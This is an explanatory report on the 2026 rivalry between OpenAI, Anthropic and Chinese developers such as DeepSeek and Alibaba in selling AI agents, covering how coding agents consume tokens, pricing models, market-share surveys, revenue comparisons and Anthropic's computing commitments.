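# How Rivalry Between Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese AI Companies Shapes the Building of AI Agents

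## Who is competing, and what are they selling?

Since 2025, a small group of American and Chinese companies has competed to sell AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor or a browser. OpenAI and Anthropic are the two main American competitors. China has a larger field, with DeepSeek and Alibaba among the best known. All of these companies build large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They now devote much of that work to automation-oriented systems, meaning models and products built mainly to complete work in place of a person rather than to converse. They targeted programming first, then general office work in 2026. They have also begun to use their agents in the research that produces the next models. This is a large part of why people who work on AI safety follow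 the rivalry, since each company largely decides for itself when a model is ready for release, while facing close competition.

### The companies

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco and became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, almost 100 million of whom pay at least $8 a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, an analysis from mid-November 2026. The company still works across a broad range of areas, including images, voice and advertising, and it plans a speaker that will let consumers use its models.

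A group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had helped develop the technology that made ChatGPT possible, according to Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's models are called Claude, and the company has concentrated on making them write code and operate other software. It sells mostly to businesses. The Hindustan Times notes that the prospectus for its stock-market listing, in which it was reportedly seeking a higher valuation than OpenAI's, barely mentions consumers.

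DeepSeek is the most specialised of the Chinese developers, since it does little besides language models. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou with money from his hedge fund. He kept control when the company first took outside investment in 2026, and most of the new investors have no vote, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, is one of the new investors. It trains a competing family of models, Hy, but also sells DeepSeek's models alongside its own in an online marketplace, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. The distinction between rival and partner is therefore less clear in China than it is between OpenAI and Anthropic.

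Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud-computing company, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, sells language models and a video generator named Seedance. Xiaomi, better known for phones, also has a language-model team. The younger companies include Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax, which builds models for text, speech and video. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, makes the GLM models and has already listed on the stock market. The other large American rivals are Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok).

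### How a coding agent works

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, which developers call a harness. The model only takes in text (and sometimes images) and puts out text, while the harness can open files and run commands on a computer.

Suppose a shop's software charges tax twice whenever a customer uses a discount code, and a programmer types a one-line message asking for a fix. The harness sends the model that message together with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model first outputs a request to search the project for "discount". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the record of the session and sends the whole record back. The model then outputs requests to open two of the files the search found. Once their contents are in the record, the model writes a short plan (remove the tax step from the discount function,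 then run the tests) and issues an edit. The harness changes the file and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should. Two tests fail because the refund page relied on the old behaviour. The harness adds the error messages to the record, the model produces a second edit, and the tests pass. The agent then lists its changes for the programmer to review.

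Companies measure and price this traffic in tokens, units of text of about three quarters of an English word. A chat answer takes few of them, perhaps 1,000 in and 500 out. The agent takes far more, because the model keeps no memory from one call to the next and the harness has to send the entire record again at every step. If the record starts at *c* tokens and grows by *d* tokens a step, then over *n* steps the model reads

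*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens in all, and the second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Take a record that starts at 10,000 tokens and gains 3,000 at each step. After 20 steps the model has read 770,000 tokens, although the final record holds only 67,000. The rest is rereading. These numbers are invented for the example, and they may be on the low side: DeepSeek gave an average input of 98,000 tokens in figures from its live service, which IT之家's *国产算力换挡提速* published on 1 December 2026.

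Sellers lower the customer's bill by caching, which means storing the processed form of text the model has already read and charging less to reread it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its newest model, lists $8 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.20 per million for cached input and $40 per million for output. At those prices, the 20-step run, with 500 tokens of output a step, costs about $1.08, excluding any fee for storing the cache. Without caching, it would cost $6.56. The chat answer costs about 3 cents. If the run lasts 200 steps and the harness never trims the record, rereading becomes the largest item, at around $12 of a $21 total. This fits DeepSeek's (2026) remark that charges for cached text often make up a large share of what agents cost. It also explains why Anthropic's 75% cut in its price for rereading, covered in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models,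 cost structures and safeguards* (2026), mattered more to people running agents than to people who chat.

So the short run costs the customer nearly 40 times as much as the chat answer. Poe Zhao, an analyst who writes the newsletter Hello China Tech, told The Wire China that agents can raise the cost of infrastructure per user by 10 to 100 times. The two figures are compatible, though his is one analyst's rough range and covers the seller's costs, while the example uses list prices.

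Mistakes push the count up further. OhmyNews calculates that if an agent gets each step wrong 15% of the time, its chance of completing a 20-step task without a mistake is 0.85 to the power of 20, or just under 4%. With a 5% error rate, the chance is 36%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, which is too pessimistic for programming, where failed tests expose many mistakes and the agent can try again. Each retry uses more tokens, though, so avoiding some of these failures adds to the expense. Office tasks seldom come with ready-made tests, so the pessimistic estimate may be closer to the truth there.

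Agents can also start other agents. A lead agent splits a job into pieces and hands each to a subagent, which has its own record and its own token bill. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) relays an extreme case from Anthropic, in which an engineer asked the model for a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. More than 1,000 subagents wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days, and the result starts up on a laptop and has a windowed interface and a login screen. This is Anthropic's own account, and the prototype is far from an operating system that people could rely on, but it shows how much computing one request can now set off.

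### From chatbots to research agents

OpenAI and Anthropic were already competing when the chatbot phase began. In late 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to speed up a rival product after the company heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Reuters reported this, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

The first widely used AI programming products completed the line of code that a programmer was typing. Claude Code, which Anthropic launched in early 2025, and OpenAI's Codex, which followed the same year, took on whole tasks. According to the Hindustan Times, coding agents then became the largest source of business for the model makers, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI because of them. According to *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum*, an analysis by the research firm Gartner,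 companies that once only supplied models to the makers of programming tools now compete with those makers by selling complete coding agents.

General work agents arrived in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both released products for people who do not program. The commercial reason is fairly clear, since the heaviest users of agents are nearly always software engineers and a few large customers account for an unusually high share of spending. In China, Tencent's newest model, Hy4, can operate a computer through its screen as well as through typed commands. According to OhmyNews, many approval systems and WeChat mini-programs have no interface through which other software can control them, so an agent that looks at the screen and clicks can automate work that older tools could not.

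The newest use is AI research itself. Anthropic recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for research loops in which the agent changes a machine-learning system, measures the effect and tries again. AI already writes more than 90% of the company's code under engineers' supervision, according to an Anthropic statement reported in StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2*. The figure doesn't show who chose the experiments or judged the results. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The rating comes from OpenAI's published safety framework, which ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities its models reach.

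### Ways of selling

A subscription buys access for a flat monthly fee, within limits. OpenAI depends heavily on subscriptions. Its paying ChatGPT users would bring in around $9 billion a year even if they all chose the $8 monthly plan, and the company expects $35 billion of revenue in 2026. Alibaba sold the November preview of its Qwen4-Max model only by subscription, for 39 to 312 yuan a month, in a plan that bundles its coding tool, office software and cloud. OhmyNews compares the plan to a mobile-phone contract because unused credit expires at the end of the month.

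Flat fees suit chat better than agents. The Wire China reported that some Claude subscribers connected their accounts to outside tools such as OpenClaw and ran workloads far heavier than conversation, until Anthropic closed the loophole. Companies can instead charge per token, usually through an API, which lets a customer's software call the model directly. Gartner finds that sellers of coding agents are moving from per-user fees towards usage-based charges, and it attributes the shift to the computing that agents consume. The newest top models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the same headline price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

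Cloud companies also resell the models. Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI has long worked with Microsoft, and it added the business version of ChatGPT to Amazon's marketplace on 9 November 2026, according to its *Product News and Updates*. The two companies' revenues are hard to compare because they record these sales differently. For example, if a customer pays $100 through a cloud partner that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 as revenue and OpenAI records $80. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method overstates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic responds that it is the principal seller and that the cloud companies only distribute its models, Reuters reported.

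Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and sell access to versions they host themselves. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash under a licence that permits commercial use. Its own hosted version costs $0.15 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.60 per million of output at off-peak times, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). Customers pay because few of them own machines that can run a model with 552 billion parameters. Other hosts can offer the same model, which limits what DeepSeek can charge. Demand has still exceeded DeepSeek's computing power, so from 16 November it capped free users' daily use and conversation length to keep capacity for paying API customers, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*.

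A company may publish the weights of one model and withhold those of the next. Alibaba said in August that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top line, but three months later it offered Qwen4-Max Preview only to subscribers. Tencent published a preview of Hy4 in August and promised to release the weights of the finished version. It hopes to earn more from its cloud and WeChat than from the model.

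OpenAI introduced advertising in February 2026, and by August it was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. Anthropic has ruled out advertising, saying it could make Claude less helpful and reward addictive products. Both companies now also have consulting businesses, backed by private equity, that help customers rebuild their work around agents. More than half of the clients whose processes Anthropic's venture Ode has helped redesign raised their profits by at least $10 million, according to an anonymous source familiar with the business quoted in the Hindustan Times, but this claim needs stronger evidence.

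### The current models

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates OpenAI's newest release to 17 November. Anthropic's came eight days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all paying users, while Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

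| Company | Strongest model on sale | Release | How customers get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | ChatGPT plans, Codex, per token |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 (Mythos 5.2 for vetted users) | 9 November 2026 | Claude plans, per token, cloud resale |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026, updated 17 October | Free weights, per token |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Monthly plan (preview version) |
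| Tencent | Hy4 | November 2026 | Per token, weights promised |

The two American models are hard to compare because the companies publish results from different tests. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of OpenAI's current model, scores 42.8%. In the launch figures that InfoCity reported, GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. Both companies have reason to emphasize the tests they win, although Anthropic's table does show Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on business workflows.

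DeepSeek's place in the table may soon change. The company is retiring its older and larger V4-Pro in favour of V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro is ready. On 8 November, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) that a limited trial of V4.1-Pro had begun. Its evidence was one developer's small private test of 50 tasks, in which the model offered as V4-Pro passed 32, up from 24 for the August version. The model's identity was inferred from this better score.

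## How is the market divided, and how quickly do customers switch?

Nobody publishes a complete count of who buys AI agents from whom. Estimates come from surveys, card payments, public code, the logs of services that pass requests to models, and the sellers' own reports. The estimates differ on which company leads, mostly because they measure different things. Several of the organisations that produce them also have a financial interest in the results.

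### Surveys of large companies

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, reported that 78% used OpenAI's models in live business operations, against 44% for Anthropic. OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. Wang, Kahl and Xu disclose that Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, publishes a rival survey that ranks Anthropic first.

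Ownership may not explain the whole difference. A16z left out start-ups, including the coding start-ups that buy heavily from Anthropic, and an outside vendor picked the executives from its own database rather than at random. The results also date from January 2026, before much of Anthropic's growth. OpenAI does seem to have led among big established companies at the time, since a separate panel of about 1,000 firms, run by the data company YipitData, had OpenAI at around 85% and Anthropic near 55%. Even then, the executives put Anthropic ahead in software development and data analysis, where agents do most of their work.

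### Payments by American firms

Ramp issues corporate cards and pays invoices for more than 70,000 American businesses, and each month it publishes the share of them that paid each AI company. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) covers October 2025, and *Anthropic's breakout month* covers January 2026. *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports the April figures, the first in which Anthropic passed OpenAI. The figures from June onwards come from Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), *Cracks in the AI thesis*, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* and, for October, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist.

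| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Level of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | earlier |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | earlier |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | earlier |
| October 2025, restated | 16.6% | 40.6% | later |
| June 2026 | 42.4% | 39.5% | later |
| July 2026 | 43.5% | 39.7% | later |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% | later |
| September 2026 | 43.8% | 40.6% | later |
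| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | later |

The earlier and later figures are inconsistent. Ramp's monthly changes for June imply that Anthropic stood at 41.0% in May and OpenAI at 39.6%, each about seven points above its published April level. Two rivals are unlikely to gain seven points in the same month. Ramp's sample was also growing, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) put it at just over 50,000 firms in May. A revision probably accounts for most of the jump.

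Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) gives restated figures for October 2025 that change the account of how Anthropic overtook OpenAI. OpenAI had the same share of firms a year later, while Anthropic's share nearly tripled. On these figures, Anthropic mostly won customers alongside OpenAI, and many of them now pay both. In October, 56.8% of firms paid for some form of AI, and the two companies' shares add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of all firms, or half of those paying for AI, must have paid both.

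Ramp counts a firm once whether it spends $20 or $20 million, and Kharazian sometimes questions the value of the measure now that so many businesses pay for several models. The data leave out free accounts and subscriptions that employees buy themselves. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, adds that technology companies are overrepresented among Ramp's customers and that big companies using other card providers are missing. Ramp also has interests of its own, since it sells a tool that routes work between models and several of its investors also back Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026).

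Chinese models barely appear in this sample. Ramp's closest proxy for their use is payment to platforms that offer many models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. In June, 5.8% of the firms that spent on AI used such a platform, and 96.4% of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Elon Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, is growing faster. Its share of firms rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%.

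None of these figures covers purchases inside China, so they can't show how DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot divide their home market.

### Code that agents sign

Some coding agents leave a mark on commits (saved work) and pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub, where programmers publish much of the world's open software. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted 214.1 million marked commits and pull requests by 2 November and attributed 83% of them to Claude Code. In the last full week of October, it found 1.6 million pull requests marked by Claude Code and 318,000 marked by OpenAI's Codex. In September 2025, Codex had led with 82,000 a week to Claude Code's 7,700.

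Claude Code's lead over Codex is credible, but the reported ratio isn't. Claude Code signs its work by default, while code that Codex writes on a programmer's own machine carries only the programmer's name. The count also misses private company code, whichever agent wrote it. Amplifying's totals are inconsistent too. It credits Claude Code with 4.2 million pull requests in its whole history, fewer than Codex's 5.1 million, yet Claude Code would exceed 4.2 million in three weeks at its current pace, so the all-time total and the current pace must come from different counting methods. In a sample of 1,805 recent public pull requests, 19.4% bore Claude Code's mark, which is a firmer minimum for its share.

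### Share of tokens and share of money

Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and applications, runs AI Gateway, a service that gives developers' software access to many companies' models. It publishes the number of tokens processed through the service and what they would cost at list prices. In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens but accounted for only 14% of the spending, while Anthropic's models accounted for 64% of the spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

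Suppose customers bought 100 tokens for $100. The open-weight models supplied 56 of those tokens for $14, or 25 cents each. The closed models supplied the other 44 for $86, or about $1.95 each. The closed tokens therefore cost 7.8 times as much, which is the ratio that Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, worked out from the same data. More generally, if a seller has a share *s* of all tokens and charges *r* times the average price of everyone else, its share of the money is

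*sr* / (*sr* + 1 − *s*).

In July, Anthropic had 30% of the tokens and charged 4.4 times as much per token as the rest, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Together, these figures imply that Anthropic took 65% of the money, which matches Vercel's figure. At that price ratio, Anthropic would take more than half the money with any token share above 18.5%. At August's prices, the open-weight models would have needed 89% of the tokens to take half.

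OpenRouter, a marketplace that also sells access to many models through one account, had a similar split in July. DeepSeek's V4 Flash handled 5.3 trillion tokens a week and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 just over 2 trillion, according to Begeek's *Anthropic garde la main sur l'argent de l'IA*. Opus cost about €1 per million tokens, so it earned about €2 million a week. V4 Flash cost a few cents per million, and even at five cents it would have earned only about €265,000. In *Model release exhaustion*, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) calculates that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens run on models below the state of the art.

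Token share is the better measure of whose models do most of the work, but spending share better indicates which companies can pay for their next model. Neither can safely be generalized to the whole market, because developers choose these services partly so they can switch freely between models.

Vercel's newest figures suggest that Anthropic's share of spending has halved since December to about 32%, while OpenAI's has risen from about 9% to nearly 15%, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. Yet Vercel had put Anthropic's share at 61% or more in every month from December to August. If both reports are right, nearly all of the fall came in September and October, and Anthropic's sales relative to everyone else's dropped by almost three quarters in those two months. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in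 September, but even a 20% cut across its whole range would only have lowered its share from 64% to 59%. Vercel says it may revise past months as its methods change, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

### Revenue

The companies' own revenue figures cover every customer, but Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI leaves out the partner's share. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion, nearly triple Anthropic's. For 2026, Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic to bring in $53 billion, and OpenAI expects to bring in $35 billion, the Hindustan Times reported.

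Anthropic's forecast would probably still be higher than OpenAI's if both used the same method, but by less. The forecasts are $18 billion apart, which is 34% of Anthropic's figure. If every Anthropic sale went through partners who kept 20%, the invented rate in the earlier example, OpenAI's method would give Anthropic $42.4 billion, still well ahead. Anthropic also sells directly, so the correction at that rate would be smaller. OpenAI's total also includes consumer subscriptions and advertising, so its sales of agents to businesses trail Anthropic's by more than the gap between the two totals. Goldman is the lead bank on Anthropic's listing and has a reason to favour a high forecast.

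Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which drew on the company's prospectus. Freedom Bunker puts revenue for the first half at $16.3 billion. If both are right, Anthropic took in roughly $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion in the first three quarters. It would then need about $19.9 billion in the fourth, 19% more than in the third, to reach Goldman's forecast. Growth of 45% a quarter is still fast enough to more than quadruple revenue in a year.

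### OpenAI's third quarter

OpenAI told investors in November that its enterprise revenue had doubled from the second quarter to the third. Discounts intended to undercut Anthropic helped, according to the Hindustan Times. Freedom Bunker, relaying the Financial Times, describes the same recovery as a doubling of the enterprise run rate and says the company's total run rate rose by more than 70%.

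The difference in wording matters because a run rate is the pace of sales at one moment, while revenue is the total for the whole quarter. If the run rate doubled smoothly between July and September, the quarter's revenue was about 1.44 times what it would have been at the starting pace. That would still be a strong recovery, but it can't be compared with Anthropic's 45% without knowing which figure OpenAI meant. OpenAI gave no dollar amount for the starting point in either account, whereas Anthropic's 45% works out to about $5 billion of added revenue.

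Outside data also suggest a shift toward OpenAI. Сизов reported in August that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers, although Ramp declined to publish the sums. In September, spending on Anthropic's tokens fell by 13% on Ramp. In October, OpenAI grew by 2.1% and Anthropic by 0.5%. On GitHub, pull requests marked as Codex's rose by 12% in the four weeks to late October, while those marked as Claude Code's fell by 2%. These changes are far smaller than a doubling, but Ramp's data omit many of the largest contracts, where discounts are likely to matter most.

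The products also played a part. Kharazian credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which developers increasingly chose, and said Anthropic's most expensive model, Fable 5, had disappointed in both adoption and practical use. He cited its price and a rule that Anthropic must keep customers' data for a time. In its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the Anthropic tokens bought by businesses on Ramp.

### What makes switching easy or hard

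Changing the model behind an application can take a single line of code on Vercel's gateway. Large contracts do little to prevent switching. Based on what businesses have told him, Kharazian says that OpenAI and Anthropic rarely commit customers to spending more than usual, and give discounts when they do. According to Ramp (2026), 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor.

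Teams on Vercel's gateway switch models often. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports that use of a new model peaks within four weeks of launch and halves in about six weeks. Clubic reports that three quarters of the teams using a model had moved on within a month of its peak. Six in ten of the teams that switched went to a different developer. These teams signed up for a service built for switching, so businesses in general switch less often.

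US export controls took Fable 5 off the market for three weeks, until 1 July, which provided a rough test of how quickly customers switch. Daily use then returned almost exactly to its old level, but nine in ten of the teams using the model in July had never used it before. Some of the former users may have finished their projects, but the result fits a market in which customers replace a missing model quickly and few come back. In August, nine in ten of Fable 5's users on the gateway scaled back their use. More of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Opus 5 is also made by Anthropic and is about half the price, so the company kept much of their business.

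Customers seem least loyal to open-weight models. Tunguz describes how DeepSeek lost its early lead on OpenRouter to MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi, and how releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek then changed the rankings again.

A complete coding agent is harder to replace than a model. A team that has written instructions for Claude Code, given it access to internal systems and learned to review its work has to repeat some of that work to switch. The Information reported that Claude Code took large numbers of companies from GitHub Copilot and Cursor around the turn of 2026, and that many have stayed despite higher bills and a stronger Codex. Wang and colleagues also found that switching was becoming harder for large companies, some of which kept older OpenAI models because they worked well enough. The evidence of fast switching comes mainly from developers who call models directly,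 which may explain much of the disagreement.

Switching models in the middle of a job costs extra because a cache works only for the model that created it, so the new model has to read the whole record from the start. At the prices in the earlier example, a 67,000-token record costs 54 cents to read without the cache and just over a cent with it. Routing software is designed to limit this cost. In one coding run that Ramp describes, the router gave 58 turns to OpenAI's cheaper Luna model and the last five to Sol, and kept both caches in use.

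### The heaviest users

Among businesses that use Ramp, 1% account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, a higher concentration than in any other kind of software Ramp tracks. In October, the top 1% of firms by AI spending paid a median of $10,200 per employee, while the median firm paid $16.32. The 200-step run in the earlier example cost $21. At that price, $10,200 buys about 490 runs per employee a month, or about 22 every working day.

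Agents probably account for much of this gap, because long jobs use many more tokens than chat. Programming is the work best suited to such jobs, and engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The median venture-backed start-up paid $76 per employee a month, compared with $7 at firms owned by private equity. Most of the work still follows office hours. Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. This suggests that employees start most runs themselves.

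Some of the largest customers are resellers, such as Cursor, which sells a programming tool and buys models on behalf of its users. According to Freedom Bunker's account of the prospectus, two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Freedom Bunker guesses that they are Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, which together brought in about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion run rate at one point that year. That is a similar share, which fits the guess but doesn't prove it. Freedom Bunker also argues that investors are paying themselves, since the fund Coatue backs both Cursor and Anthropic. The shared ownership is a reason to be cautious about this revenue, but Cursor has paying customers of its own, and nobody has shown how much of its spending depends on investors' money.

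Such buyers can also become competitors. Tunguz notes that Cursor trained its own model, Composer, on top of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. This gives Cursor a way to serve programmers without paying Anthropic. Still, Anthropic is relying more on large customers. YipitData estimates that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers provided 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier.

Customer support is the clearest sign of demand beyond programming. Its share of the spending Ramp can classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects these teams to favour fast, cheap models, so as the customer base widens, the two leaders may earn less per customer than they do from engineers.

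## Why does each company feel it must keep releasing stronger models?

Anthropic earns most of its money from its newest models, and it can comfortably pay for its computing contracts only if sales keep growing. Like OpenAI, it also expects its agents to speed up research on the next model, so a rival's lead worries it more than it would in most software markets. Much of the evidence comes from the prospectus Anthropic published before it went public in November 2026. Its figures are fairly reliable because investors can sue over false statements. But Anthropic also wrote the prospectus to sell shares, and companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves later. OpenAI has filed for a listing confidentially, so outsiders know less about its finances.

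### How long a model earns money

In the third quarter of 2026, over 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from model versions it had released since the start of April, according to a passage of its prospectus quoted in *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) by the finance newsletter OnlyCFO. An ordinary software company can sell a product for years after paying to build it, but Anthropic's models earn most of their money within months.

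Anthropic might have lost less than 80% of its revenue if it had released nothing since March. Most customers using the newer models probably switched from an older Claude, and many would have stayed with the older one for a while. Anthropic also counts "model versions", so even a modest update such as Opus 5.5 counts as a new model. According to OnlyCFO, the customers Anthropic already had a year earlier now pay about nine times as much in total, though a few very large buyers may account for much of that increase.

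How much a company loses by not releasing stronger models depends on what its rivals release. Anthropic may have felt this in the third quarter, when its growth fell from 145% to 45%. thezvi, a newsletter writer who went through the prospectus in detail, thinks growth slowed because users disliked a run of Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 in September. Its run rate rose by $10 billion in October to $81 billion, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* (2026).

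If Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying one month's revenue by 12, though it may use another method, it would have taken in about $5.9 billion in September and $6.75 billion in October. The total for the quarter leaves about $5.5 billion a month for July and August. On these numbers, sales grew by 5% or 6% a month over the summer and by 14% in October, the first full month of Opus 5.5. That fits thezvi's explanation, but one good month is weak evidence because Anthropic had also cut its prices in September, and some people attribute the summer slowdown to the season.

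Older models also fall in price. Morningstar's measure of the cost of processing text fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, Yeni Şafak reported, halving about every four months. Part of the fall probably reflects customers moving to cheaper models, so the price of any single model fell more slowly.

Anthropic looks less profitable once the short life of its models is taken into account. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion, so it kept about 85 cents of each dollar, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That excludes the cost of developing the models, which accountants record separately as research. When OnlyCFO moved half of the research budget, a share it calls arbitrary, into the cost of sales, the 85 cents fell to 55.5. This implies a research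 budget of about $9.7 billion for the half-year. Moving the whole budget would leave only about 26 cents. The true figure is probably in between, because some of the research prepares for models well beyond the next one. Either way, Anthropic spends a large part of its research budget on keeping the revenue it already has.

### Bills that do not fall with sales

Anthropic rents most of its computing power under long contracts and has to order it early, since it links its 2026 revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. If it orders too little, it has to turn customers away and delay research, but it still has to pay for any capacity it doesn't need.

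Reports of how much the company has promised to pay range from $417 billion to $895 billion because journalists worked from successive versions of the prospectus and counted different contracts.

| Total | Version of the prospectus | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, September | Six partners over about a decade |
| About $450 billion | Confidential draft, October | Cloud deals over seven to ten years, without the Broadcom leases |
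| $417 billion | Public filing, 26 October | Agreements with terms of one to 20 years |
| Up to $807 billion | Same filing, added up by newspapers | Firm contracts plus spending that Anthropic can cancel or may never make |
| $895.4 billion | Amended filing, 2 November | Anthropic's own total through 2045 |

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report, breaks down the September total. It lists minimum payments of $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, plus $161.2 billion of largely non-cancellable leases on equipment from the chip company Broadcom. These add up to about $414 billion, or 80% of the total, which matches the share that Anthropic said it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The rest is a deal with Elon Musk's xAI, which Anthropic can largely cancel at 90 days' notice, and chips from AMD.

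By October the draft also included up to $86 billion for Nvidia chips from smaller cloud companies. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, puts all commitments at over $600 billion, roughly the sum of the $450 billion in cloud deals and the Broadcom leases.

The public filing left the overall sum blank. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) relays Fortune's figure of $417 billion, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031. It is unclear exactly which contracts make up the $417 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, added up everything in the filing and reached $807 billion. MarketWatch reached the same number, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments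 Through 2045* (2026) cautions against treating it as a fixed debt, because it mixes firm commitments with potential ones. A week later, Anthropic gave the sum as $895 billion. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that nearly $450 billion of this falls due by the end of 2030. That amount is unrelated to the $450 billion of cloud deals in the October draft.

Spread evenly over seven to ten years, $417 billion comes to $42 billion to $60 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, $16.3 billion, would not have covered half a year of those payments. In the third quarter it took in about $16.9 billion, or almost $68 billion a year, and at that pace the payments would have taken 62% to 88% of its revenue.

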